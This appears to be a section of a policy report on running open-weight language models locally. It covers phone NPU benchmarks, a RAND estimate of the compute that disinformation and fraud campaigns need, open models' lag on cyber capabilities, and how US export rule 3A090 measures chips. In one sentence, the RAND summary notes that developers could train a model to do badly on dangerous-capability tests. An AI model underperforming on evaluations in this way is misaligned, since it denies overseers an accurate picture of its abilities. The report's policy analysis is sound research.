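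It is less true of mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at almost 20 GB, doesn't fit in a 16 GB phone and would leave a 24 GB phone with about 4 GB for everything else. Very low-bit models are more promising. Bonsai 27B, the version of Qwen3.6-27B with three-valued weights, needs about 6 GB, so it would fit in a 16 GB phone, where it could generate at most about 10 tokens a second.

Newer models also have smaller KV caches. Qwen3.5-4B uses ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, and the other 24 keep a fixed-size summary of the text. At 32,768 tokens, its stored context takes just over 1 GiB, compared with 4.5 GiB for the older Qwen3-4B.

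Software can also waste memory. The CPU and NPU use different weight layouts, so some programs that run on both keep two copies of the weights. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B needed over 6 GB with two copies and about 3.1 GB when the NPU handled both phases. Hao and colleagues ran the same model in about 1.3 GiB.

### Four phones and five programs

Cai and colleagues, a team led by Tsinghua University, made the most thorough comparison of a phone's three processors. They tested more than 400 configurations on the Xiaomi 14, 15 and 17 and the OnePlus 15, which each have 16 GB of memory and together cover three generations of Snapdragon chips. They ran five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, all with 4-bit weights, in five programs: llama.cpp, Alibaba's MNN, Qualcomm's GENIE, and the research and community projects MLLM and MLC-LLM.

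Each test measured how fast a program read a 256-token prompt or generated 256 tokens. The table gives the highest speed, in tokens per second, that any program reached on the OnePlus 15.

| Model | Prefill: CPU | Prefill: GPU | Prefill: NPU | Decode: CPU | Decode: GPU | Decode: NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288 | 987 | 2,322 | 72 | 64 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 300 | 755 | 1,464 | 56 | 50 | 34 |
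| Llama 3.2 3B | 110 | 358 | 886 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59 | 172 | 1,411 | 14 | 13 | 17 |

The NPU is by far the fastest at prefill with every model. In decode, the CPU is fastest with the three smaller models, with the GPU close behind, but the NPU is slightly faster than the CPU with the 7B model. That result and several of the NPU's other best speeds depend on rounding the activations as well as the weights, which makes the model less accurate.

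### Why the NPU falls behind in decode

This is partly because the NPU has a slower direct path to main memory, at 39.7 GB/s compared with 57–60 GB/s for the CPU and GPU. The CPU also has a cache of about 12 MB, compared with 1 MB for the NPU, so it can cache more of the data it uses repeatedly.

The NPU has a second, faster route. A separate copying engine can move data from main memory into the 8 MB of local memory at 74 GB/s, and the NPU can then read it from there at 109 GB/s. If the program does one step after the other, the effective speed is:

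1 ÷ (1/74 + 1/109) ≈ 44 GB/s

Copying the next piece of data while the NPU works on the current one raises the limit to 74 GB/s, more than the CPU can achieve. This takes careful programming, and the copying engine reaches full speed only for operations on more than 1 MB of data. GENIE appears to use this method, since it generated 13.6 tokens a second with the 7B model on the Xiaomi 15. That speed requires reading nearly 50 GB/s of weights, more than the direct path can supply.

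Cai and colleagues found that the NPU handled large weight matrices about as fast as the CPU did, but was 10 to 13 times slower at the small multiplications in attention, which compare the new token with the KV cache. These multiplications are too small to keep the NPU busy while each piece of data arrives, so it is idle much of the time.

Starting each operation on the NPU also takes time. Generating one token involves about 533 operations, and in llama.cpp the CPU has to send each one to the NPU. A round trip takes 20–30 microseconds, although many operations need only 1–3 microseconds of useful work. If none of these trips overlapped, they would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token, while the OnePlus 15's CPU can generate a whole token with Qwen2.5-1.5B in 18 milliseconds.

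QNN avoids most of these trips by running the whole graph at once, but the graph's fixed shape wastes computation. A graph built for 4,096 tokens of context processes all 4,096 positions for every new token, even if the conversation has only 50 tokens so far. Llama 3.2 1B generated 61.6 tokens a second with a graph built for 16 tokens and 47.0 with one built for 4,096. The number of tokens generated had almost no effect on speed.

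### A tenfold gap between programs

With Qwen2.5-1.5B on the OnePlus 15's NPU, GENIE processed prompts at 1,464 tokens a second, MNN at 701 and llama.cpp at 115. MNN and GENIE both use Qualcomm's library, but MNN runs attention on the CPU and the rest on the NPU, so it loses time moving data between them and changing the data's layout.

llama.cpp was slowest because its developers had written their own NPU routines, and the main one used only the vector units. On 16-bit numbers, those reach 0.33 trillion operations a second, compared with 8 trillion for the matrix unit. With prompts of 256 tokens, llama.cpp's matrix multiplication took 27 to 31 times as many clock cycles as Qualcomm's. In decode, where the matrix unit has little to offer, the two programs were much closer.

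llama.cpp has since caught up to a large extent. The version that Chen, Ni and colleagues used in October 2026 processes prompts on the matrix unit. Their timings imply that it reads about 500 tokens a second with a 4B model on a Snapdragon 8 Elite. On the same chip, Cai and colleagues had measured 34 tokens a second with a 3B model. An owner of a two-year-old phone could get an improvement of this size from a software update.

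### What rounding the activations costs

GENIE can round activations to 16-bit integers, which makes the NPU's computations much simpler. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, this made both phases 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast and cut the energy per token by 54–67%.

Sixteen bits would be enough if small groups of activations had their own scales, as weights do in llama.cpp's formats. GENIE uses one scale and offset for a whole block of activations, which can contain 262,144 numbers, and sets both in advance from sample text. One unusually large activation makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Perplexity rose by 20.7% for the 1B model and 4.7% for the 3B. Across all five models, the best NPU results with rounded activations had perplexity 10–42% higher than on the CPU.

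In Kurt's tests of llama.cpp's formats, a 22% rise in perplexity came with a nine-point drop on school math problems. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the larger losses on the NPU are probably noticeable in use.

Coarse scales for the weights can do even more damage. Hao and colleagues compared two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same kind of math problems. The version made for QNN, which has one scale for each column of a weight matrix, solved 3.4% of them, while the version with a scale for each small group of weights solved 32.6%.

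### Using the idle matrix unit

A tile in the matrix unit has 32 rows, but ordinary decode fills only one of them, with a single token. The unit could process 32 tokens in the same time. Three research teams have tried to fill the empty rows with useful work.

#### Several answers at once

In work first posted in September 2025, Hao and colleagues have a small model generate up to 16 answers to the same question in parallel, which is batching for a single user. A second model scores the answers, and the software keeps the best one. In a variant called beam search, the second model scores unfinished answers and the software drops the weak ones.

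On two sets of math problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B with this method could beat single answers from the 3B model, and the 3B could likewise beat the 7B. Generating eight answers at once, the 1.5B model was about as accurate as the 3B and used less energy to decode. It also needs about half the memory.

The weights had to be stored in the order that the matrix unit uses, and each small group of weights needed its own scale. This layout made the multiplication up to 19 times as fast as with the usual order.

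Speed still doesn't grow in proportion to the number of answers. The final step, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, runs on the CPU because the NPU can't address enough memory. With 16 answers, this step takes about half the total time. The reported resource use also covers only the model that generates the answers, not the 1.5-billion-parameter model that scores them. The method works best on questions where a scorer can recognize a good answer, which so far are mostly math questions.

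#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also fills more rows, because the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. Checking the extra tokens added a lot of time on the Macs, but on the Hexagon, checking up to about 32 tokens takes nearly the same time as checking one.

Chen, Xu and colleagues used this for tasks such as summarizing a document, where the guesses can come from the document itself. With existing methods, the guesses were so short that about 75% of the NPU's capacity stayed idle, and another 22% went to guesses the model rejected. The team improved the guesses with predictions the model had already made during prefill, and reused rejected guesses that might fit a little later. They also ran the swap from the prefill graph to the decode graph alongside other work, because it had taken 29% of decoding time in one test.

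The complete system was 1.14 to 3.81 times as fast as running on the NPU without speculation, and 1.06 to 1.78 times as fast as using the CPU for decode. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained most on summaries, where the time per token fell from 57 to 15 milliseconds on one phone. The system used less than 500 MB of extra memory.

Speculative decoding saves less time when answers are short. The agent in *Tandem* reads about 650 tokens per step and answers with about 14, and llama.cpp's built-in speculative decoding slowed each step from 1.96 to 2.55 seconds. Qwen3.5-4B summarizes earlier text in a running state, so the program needs copies of earlier states to undo a wrong guess. Saving those copies shifted processing of the whole prompt from the matrix unit to the vector units. Chen and colleagues shifted only the last three tokens of each batch to the vector units, reduced the work of checking guesses, and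 reused more of the previous prompt. Together, these changes cut the step to 1.38 seconds.

#### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks, often 32, and predicts them all together rather than one after another. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores and repeats until the block is full. With a block of 32, the matrix unit has 32 tokens to work on in each pass.

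In *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU*, Wang, Sun and Ren (2026) ran LLaDA-8B, an open-weight diffusion language model. One pass over 32 tokens took 4.2 seconds on the CPU of a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone and 0.48 seconds on its NPU. Their program also starts on the next block before finishing the current one and lets the CPU revise doubtful tokens in the background. With these additions, it was 17 to 42 times as fast as a CPU version that already reused earlier results.

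They also report speeds up to 3.9 times those of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, although Llama was faster on the oldest of their three phones. Llama could probably have run much faster. In their detailed test, LLaDA-8B took 16 seconds to produce 128 tokens, or 8 a second, while Cai and colleagues got 13 a second from Qwen2.5-7B, also an ordinary model, on the CPU of a phone with the same chip. The Qwen figure excludes the time taken to read the prompt, but a short prompt would add only a few seconds.

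On samples of 200 questions, LLaDA solved 43.5% of the math problems, compared with 30–31% for Llama, but scored 49.5% on a test of common sense where Llama scored 60–67%. Long answers are difficult because the NPU's address space fills up. In a test that requested 512 tokens, the phone produced 401.

### Battery and heat

The NPU saves energy when it has enough tokens to process together. Cai and colleagues read the energy counters built into the phones' chips. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the OnePlus 15:

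| Processor and program | Prefill, joules per 1,000 tokens | Decode, joules per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 15 | 97 |
| GPU, llama.cpp | 11 | 140 |
| NPU, GENIE | 5.6 | 320 |
| NPU, MLLM with rounded activations | 4.1 | 87 |

In prefill, the NPU uses about a third of the CPU's energy, but in decode, GENIE uses more than three times as much as the CPU. Some of this excess is due to poor tuning. Cai and colleagues estimate that changing how often the CPU checks on the NPU, when the NPU goes to sleep and how fast the CPU runs could cut GENIE's decode energy by 53%, to about 150 joules, while reducing speed by 14%. Slowing the CPU's clock can also save about half the energy of decoding on the CPU, so tuning alone doesn't make the NPU use less energy than the CPU in decode.

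A typical 5,000 mAh phone battery stores about 69,000 joules. A 1,000-token answer from Qwen2.5-7B on the CPU takes 440 joules, or 0.6% of the charge. Occasional questions therefore use little of the battery, but continuous generation draws about 6 watts and would empty it in three hours.

An idle model can drain the battery too. In *Tandem*, a phone with a model loaded and the screen off drew 0.76 watts instead of 0.25 because llama.cpp's NPU software kept the Hexagon at full readiness. Keeping the model ready for five minutes used as much energy as 12 to 15 of the agent's steps. When Chen and colleagues stopped keeping the NPU at full readiness but left the weights in memory, the phone drew 0.22 watts.

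Most of the speeds in this section come from cool phones. Cai and colleagues cooled each phone until its battery was below 28 °C, turned off the screen and closed other apps, and saw no slowdown from heat. Chen and colleagues attached a 15-watt cooler to their main phone for the speed tests. Yang and colleagues found that continuous inference heats devices enough to cause severe throttling, in which the chip slows down to avoid overheating. Speeds are therefore likely to be lower during long sessions.

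### Running a model without the NPU

A phone can run an open-weight model without its NPU. The CPU can run every model in the Tsinghua study, usually generates text fastest, and avoids the accuracy loss from GENIE's rounding. For a short question, the first word appears within a second or two.

The NPU matters mainly for long prompts. At the speeds measured on the OnePlus 15, reading 2,048 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B would take about 35 seconds on the CPU, 12 on the GPU and 1.5 on the NPU. An agent has to read a new screen before every action, so the delays add up. With the 4B model in *Tandem*, each text step took 11 to 12 seconds on the CPU, 5 on the GPU and 1.4 on the NPU. Over a 20-step task, the user would wait almost four minutes on the CPU and under half a minute on the NPU. The NPU makes such an agent fast enough to be practical, but not more capable. In a test on 510 recorded steps, the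 agent chose the right action 265 times.

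## RAND's estimate of the computing power that harmful campaigns need

Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that the open-weight models people can run without a discrete GPU are good enough to do harm, or soon will be. The work is a position paper dated January 30, 2026, and Puri works at RAND, an American policy research organization.

Current rules mostly target large amounts of computing. US export controls limit sales of the fastest chips, and the EU's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Every model in Puri's study is below that threshold and has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Some much larger models are below it too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

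### From past campaigns to chip speeds

Puri started with four kinds of documented misuse: email fraud against a company, political disinformation, voice-cloning scams, and fake nude images used for extortion. Puri broke each into generation tasks, meaning a number of texts, images or audio clips to produce in a given time. To find the cost of each task, Puri ran popular open models on an Nvidia V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, with a tool that counts arithmetic operations and memory traffic. The speed that a campaign needs is then:

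operations per second = (number of items × operations per item) ÷ time available

The same formula with bytes in place of operations gives the memory bandwidth.

The historical cases leave much unknown, such as how large a model the campaign would need. Puri therefore drew random values from a plausible range for each unknown, repeated this many times, and took the range that covered the middle 95% of the results. Puri then widened that range tenfold at each end. The higher upper limit allows for work that the simulation leaves out, such as long reasoning before each answer, and the lower bottom limit allows for more efficient software.

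The disinformation campaign would need little computing power. In the original campaign, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum in two weeks. At the top of Puri's ranges, a model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens in 15 days, or 10 million tokens at 7.7 a second. A 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits reads 60 GB of weights per token, so without batching the campaign needs about 460 GB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly half of what a V100 can deliver. With the tenfold margin, it would need six V100s.

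### What fits on one chip

Puri compared the results with the V100 and Apple's M2 Ultra, a Mac chip from 2023, both of which Puri describes as free of US export controls. For all four campaigns, a large part of the estimated range fell within what one of these chips can do. Ten V100s would exceed every upper bound, including the tenfold margins, and Puri found that they would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. The computing work for most of the campaigns is easy to divide among several chips. Live voice fraud is probably the hardest, because the software has to answer within a second or two.

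The V100 is a discrete GPU, so its results are of little use for judging a rule that restricts discrete GPUs. The M2 Ultra is the better test, since its GPU is integrated and its memory bandwidth is nearly as high. Much weaker machines would also be adequate for generating text. The 16-core Ryzen desktop in the llama.cpp tests generated 6 tokens a second with a dense 8B model on its CPU alone. At that speed, it would take 5 to 19 days to generate the 2.5 to 10 million tokens in Puri's disinformation case, not counting the time to read prompts. Generating images takes far more arithmetic, so a CPU would be at a much greater disadvantage for that task.

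Puri counted arithmetic and bandwidth but left out memory capacity. A 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 60 GB, which is too large for a single Nvidia V100, sold with 16 or 32 GB. In practice, quantization mostly removes this problem. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes up 17 GB, which fits on the larger V100 and on many ordinary PCs.

### Could governments lower the thresholds?

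Puri argues that lowering the present limits to stop these campaigns would disrupt ordinary business and research first, and estimated the total computing that five common workloads need. For comparison, the last row of the table gives a figure for the disinformation campaign, calculated as 2 × parameters × tokens from Puri's ranges for both.

| Workload | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls in a 20-seat call center for 8 hours | 10–100 |
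| Screening email for phishing in a 1,000-person organization for 8 hours | 100–1,000 |
| Recognizing objects from a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1–10 million |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000–600,000 |

The table doesn't support Puri's claim that each of the five ordinary workloads needs more computing than any of the campaigns. In the table, the disinformation campaign needs at least ten times as much as the call center or the email screening, and its estimate overlaps with those for two of the other three workloads. The email screening figure also seems to contain an error. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens, but the product is 10 million. Correcting this would raise the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations,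 about the same as the smallest version of the disinformation campaign.

Puri's policy conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. Rules on chips limit how fast a chip can calculate, but a slow chip can reach any total given enough time, and a disinformation campaign has weeks. A speed limit low enough to prevent such a campaign would have to cover ordinary desktop computers, which would also restrict everything else people use them for.

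Puri would rather see governments test models directly for dangerous abilities, support AI tools for defense, build filters and watermarks into models, and make institutions and the public harder to deceive. The paper describes problems with each. Developers could train a model to do badly on the tests, for example, and the script for a phone scam can look much like ordinary telemarketing. Filters and watermarks are weakest for open-weight models, because users control the software and can often remove them.

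### Are models this small good enough?

The estimate assumes that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters is capable enough for these campaigns. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved this, but cites several experiments with human subjects. In one, by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models as small as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In others, people recognized fake faces and synthetic voices from very small models only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The evidence for phishing emails is indirect because it comes from Claude 3.5, a large closed model. Open models of about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' preferences in chat, but a model that people like to chat with may not be equally good at deceiving them.

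Puri also argues that small models are improving quickly. Puri downloaded the scores of more than 5,000 models from a leaderboard for open models that Hugging Face used to run, and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The model size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the four other score levels in the study, but the tenfold figure applies only to the 35% level, which is a middling score given that the best model had 52%.

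For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten the score by then and used the 25th percentile of their sizes as the size "needed". This is not the size of the smallest model that could beat the score. It can also fall simply because people upload more variants of small models, which are the cheapest to make.

The data are also older than the paper. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. Newer scores suggest the trend has continued. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 671 billion parameters. Nine months later, the hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 144.9 with about a nineteenth as many parameters. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is safer to treat the scores as equal. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, released the same month,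 scored only 1.2 points higher than the smaller one.

Benchmark scores can overstate how capable small models are. Puri and Epoch AI both warn that developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests without making it more useful. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting companies that run the open models badly.

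### How far open models trail the frontier

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on the index and found the latest date when the best closed model at the time lost to it in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. This is a lenient standard, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

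The most recent figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open model. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from an American company, was 177 days behind. All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the lag behind the strongest existing systems is longer.

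Few people can run the leading open models at home, however. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 620 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, more than the largest Mac Studio holds. In August 2025, Epoch AI asked the question for a single gaming card instead. It allowed models of up to 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, at 4 bits, and found these average lags:

| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
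| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences in chat) | 12.4 |

The lag is longest on the one measure based on user preferences, which fits the suspicion that small models look better on standard tests than in use.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings up to late October 2026, has no newer version of the gaming-card measurement. A rough estimate from the index scores puts the lag at about ten months, within the old range. Closed models had passed the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and the Qwen model came out in February 2026. A desktop CPU can run a model of this design at a comfortable speed, so it doesn't need a gaming card.

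The gaming-card figure may also overstate how far behind local users are. Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which excludes most large mixture-of-experts models. A Mac with 512 GB of memory or a server with a large amount of ordinary memory can hold many of those models, so its owner may be closer to four months behind than ten.

### Does the gravest misuse need more?

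Spam, scams and fake images do damage, but governments worry more about attacks on infrastructure and about biological weapons. One argument for limiting hardware is that such attacks need the most capable models or a great deal of computing power, so limits would hold them back even if small-time fraud continued. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more computing power directly means more harm, but argues that scale and harm don't always go together. Someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen, for example, might need very little computing power. Puri gives no measurement for the pathogen case, and notes elsewhere that the attacker would still need a laboratory.

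Researchers have measured much more in cybersecurity, where model size does seem to matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open models it thought most likely to lead the field. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it estimates that they are 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The gap was smallest on short tasks that test a single skill. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index.

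Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones has stayed roughly stable while both have become far more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI has since reached a similar result with another model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Kimi's weights became public in November, five months later.

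The same model can also do more with more computing power. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. With a limit of 2 million tokens per task, the model could handle tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours, and with 10 million tokens, it could handle tasks that would take 10.5 hours.

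Large token budgets are not necessarily expensive, though. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the 32-step network, and at list prices a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could carry out a serious attack for about $1,000 of computing.

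Those prices are for models running in data centers. On the EPYC server with one gaming card, described earlier, 100 million tokens with a model like DeepSeek-R1 would take about a day if nearly all of them were text to read, and almost two months if the model had to generate them all. A single local machine is therefore a poor tool for an attacker who needs many long attempts, but it could manage a few. (The section on a rule for discrete GPUs takes up how many machines large-scale use would need.)

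So far, the evidence on small models covers persuasion and deception, while the evidence on serious cyberattacks comes from large models, but this may change. If the lag of 6 to 12 months for a gaming card applied to cyberattacks, models on one card would match Claude Mythos 5 by the middle of 2027. They would probably take longer, because open models have trailed most on long tasks and public tests tend to understate the gap. People who have computers with enough memory may not have to wait. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as large as Kimi K3, it would fit on four of the largest Macs, none of which has a discrete GPU.

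## US export controls: which chips they count

The United States already restricts some AI chips by requiring a license to export them to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licenses. It selects chips by how fast they calculate and by whether their makers design or market them for data centers, so the rules can exclude some discrete GPUs and cover chips that aren't GPUs.

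The US restricts chip exports to keep certain countries, above all China, from training and running advanced models at scale. In its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among its concerns. BIS did not write the controls to stop one person from running a 27-billion-parameter model at home, so it would be unfair to fault them for allowing it. That reasoning applies less well to disinformation, which BIS does list as a concern, because Puri estimates that a campaign may need only a few old chips.

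The controls also don't cover sales inside the United States. Exporters need a license to ship chips to three groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. On November 19, 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies can still receive chips in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

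### What entry 3A090 measures

AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, in the US list of controlled goods. Its current paragraphs a and b date from October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced a more complicated version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November changes, lists no change to the speed thresholds.

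The entry covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that exceed certain speeds. Its examples include GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, vision processors, co-processors, programmable chips and custom chips. Whether a processor sits on its own card or has its own memory makes no difference.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

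MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Data sheets usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does a chip that does 600 trillion at 8 bits.

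Weighting by bit length stops a chip from looking faster just because it works with smaller numbers. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the calculation uses the longer one. Speeds that rely on skipping zeros (sparsity) don't count, so exporters have to halve many of the figures in Nvidia's advertising.

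The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Only dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding a large die with older, planar transistors.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
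| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 mm² of silicon has a density of 6.7, so it falls under paragraph a. With 500 mm², the density is 4.0 and the chip falls under paragraph b. With 800 mm², the density is 2.5 and neither paragraph covers it. The 800 mm² chip does as much arithmetic as the smaller ones, but a data center using it needs more silicon for the same total.

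### Chips for data centers and chips for everyone else

The controls depend on a chip's intended market as well as its speed. Paragraphs a and b don't apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. The entry covers every chip at 4,800 or above, but exporters can use two license exceptions for those not designed or marketed for data centers. One of them, Notified Advanced Computing, requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping.

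| | For data centers | For other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph a, TPP 4,800 or more | license needed | license needed, but exceptions available |
| Paragraph a, TPP below 4,800 | license needed | not covered |
| Paragraph b | license needed, but exceptions available | not covered |

This test depends on the use the maker intended, so it exempts most gaming cards, laptops and phones. The same chip could need a license in a server but not in a desktop computer, and a buyer can still put desktop computers in a data center.

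BIS uses a different test for companies that manufacture or package chips for others. It presumes that an advanced logic chip belongs in paragraph a and is meant for data centers until the manufacturer shows otherwise. A data sheet from an approved or authorized designer is enough. Without one, the manufacturer or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without high-bandwidth memory have higher limits of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The test is meant to catch designers who hide what a chip is for. The November 2026 rule closed some of these ways of overcoming the presumption to designers from countries that need a license.

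### Calculating TPP for real chips

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity:

990 × 16 = 15,840

That is more than three times the top threshold. The H100's die is about 814 mm², which gives it a performance density of 19.5, so it also meets a.2.

Nvidia rates the GeForce RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a figure that includes sparsity. Halving it to remove sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704. This gaming card, sold in American shops, therefore falls under paragraph a, though the exceptions for other markets can apply to it. Nvidia also made a slower version for China, the RTX 5090 D, rated at 2,375 trillion on the same basis. Its TPP is 4,750, just under the limit.

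#### The M5 Ultra

Apple's chip is harder to estimate because Apple (2026) gives only a relative speed, up to 4.3 times the peak AI compute of the M3 Ultra. In *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, tzakharko independently measured the matrix units in an iPhone's GPU, which has five cores of the same design. Scaling the result to the 40 cores of an M5 Max gave an estimate of 70 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The measured gain over the previous generation was about fourfold at equal clock speed, which fits Apple's claim.

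The M5 Ultra consists of two M5 Max chips joined together, according to MacRumors' *Apple Debuts M5 Ultra* (2026). Doubling the estimate gives 140 trillion operations for the GPU, or a TPP of 2,240. TPP also includes the Neural Engine. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) puts the peak of the M5's version at about 19.6 trillion operations at 16 bits. If the M5 Ultra has two of these, they add 627:

(140 + 39.2) × 16 ≈ 2,870

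Even if the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units counted separately from its matrix units, the total would be only about 4,000, plus a little for the CPU. The M5 Ultra is therefore below 4,800, and Apple sells it as a desktop chip, so paragraphs a and b don't apply.

If Apple designed or marketed the same chip for data centers, it would probably fall under paragraph b. Its TPP of 2,870 is above the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density would reach 1.6 if the dies covered less than about 1,800 mm². A later Ultra chip with about two-thirds more arithmetic throughput would reach a TPP of 4,800 and fall under paragraph a whatever its market. That increase would be much smaller than the one from the M3 Ultra to the M5 Ultra.

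#### Server CPUs

A CPU without matrix units has a very low TPP. AMD's EPYC 9355, the processor in the DeepSeek server described earlier, has 32 cores and a top speed of 4.4 GHz. At 64 operations per core per clock cycle, it does about 9 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 290.

Intel's AMX matrix units could bring a server CPU close to the TPP threshold of 4,800. The KTransformers paper gives a calculated peak of 73.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second for a 36-core Xeon, or about 2 trillion per core. At the same rate per core, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P would reach 262 trillion, for a TPP of about 4,190. A 15% higher clock speed would put it over the threshold.

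Intel makes this chip for data centers, so the exemption for chips made for other markets does not apply. Based on the calculations alone, the Xeon would fall under paragraph b if its dies cover less than about 2,600 mm², or under paragraph a at the higher clock speed. However, it is unclear whether the entry covers general-purpose CPUs. Its examples do not mention CPUs, but they are introduced by the word "include", so the list is not exhaustive.

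TPP also overstates the practical speed of this kind of chip, because it uses the theoretical peak. The LIA project measured only 40 trillion operations a second on Intel's Granite Rapids, the generation that includes the 6980P.

| Chip | Trillion operations/s, without sparsity | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 at 16 bits | 15,840 | paragraph a |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | paragraph a, with exceptions |
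| Intel Xeon 6980P | about 262 at 16 bits | about 4,190 | probably paragraph b, if CPUs count |
| Apple M5 Ultra | about 179 at 16 bits | about 2,870 | not covered, because of its market |
| Nvidia RTX Spark | about 500 at 4 bits | about 2,000 | not covered, because of its market |
| Nvidia V100 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | not covered, because of its low density |
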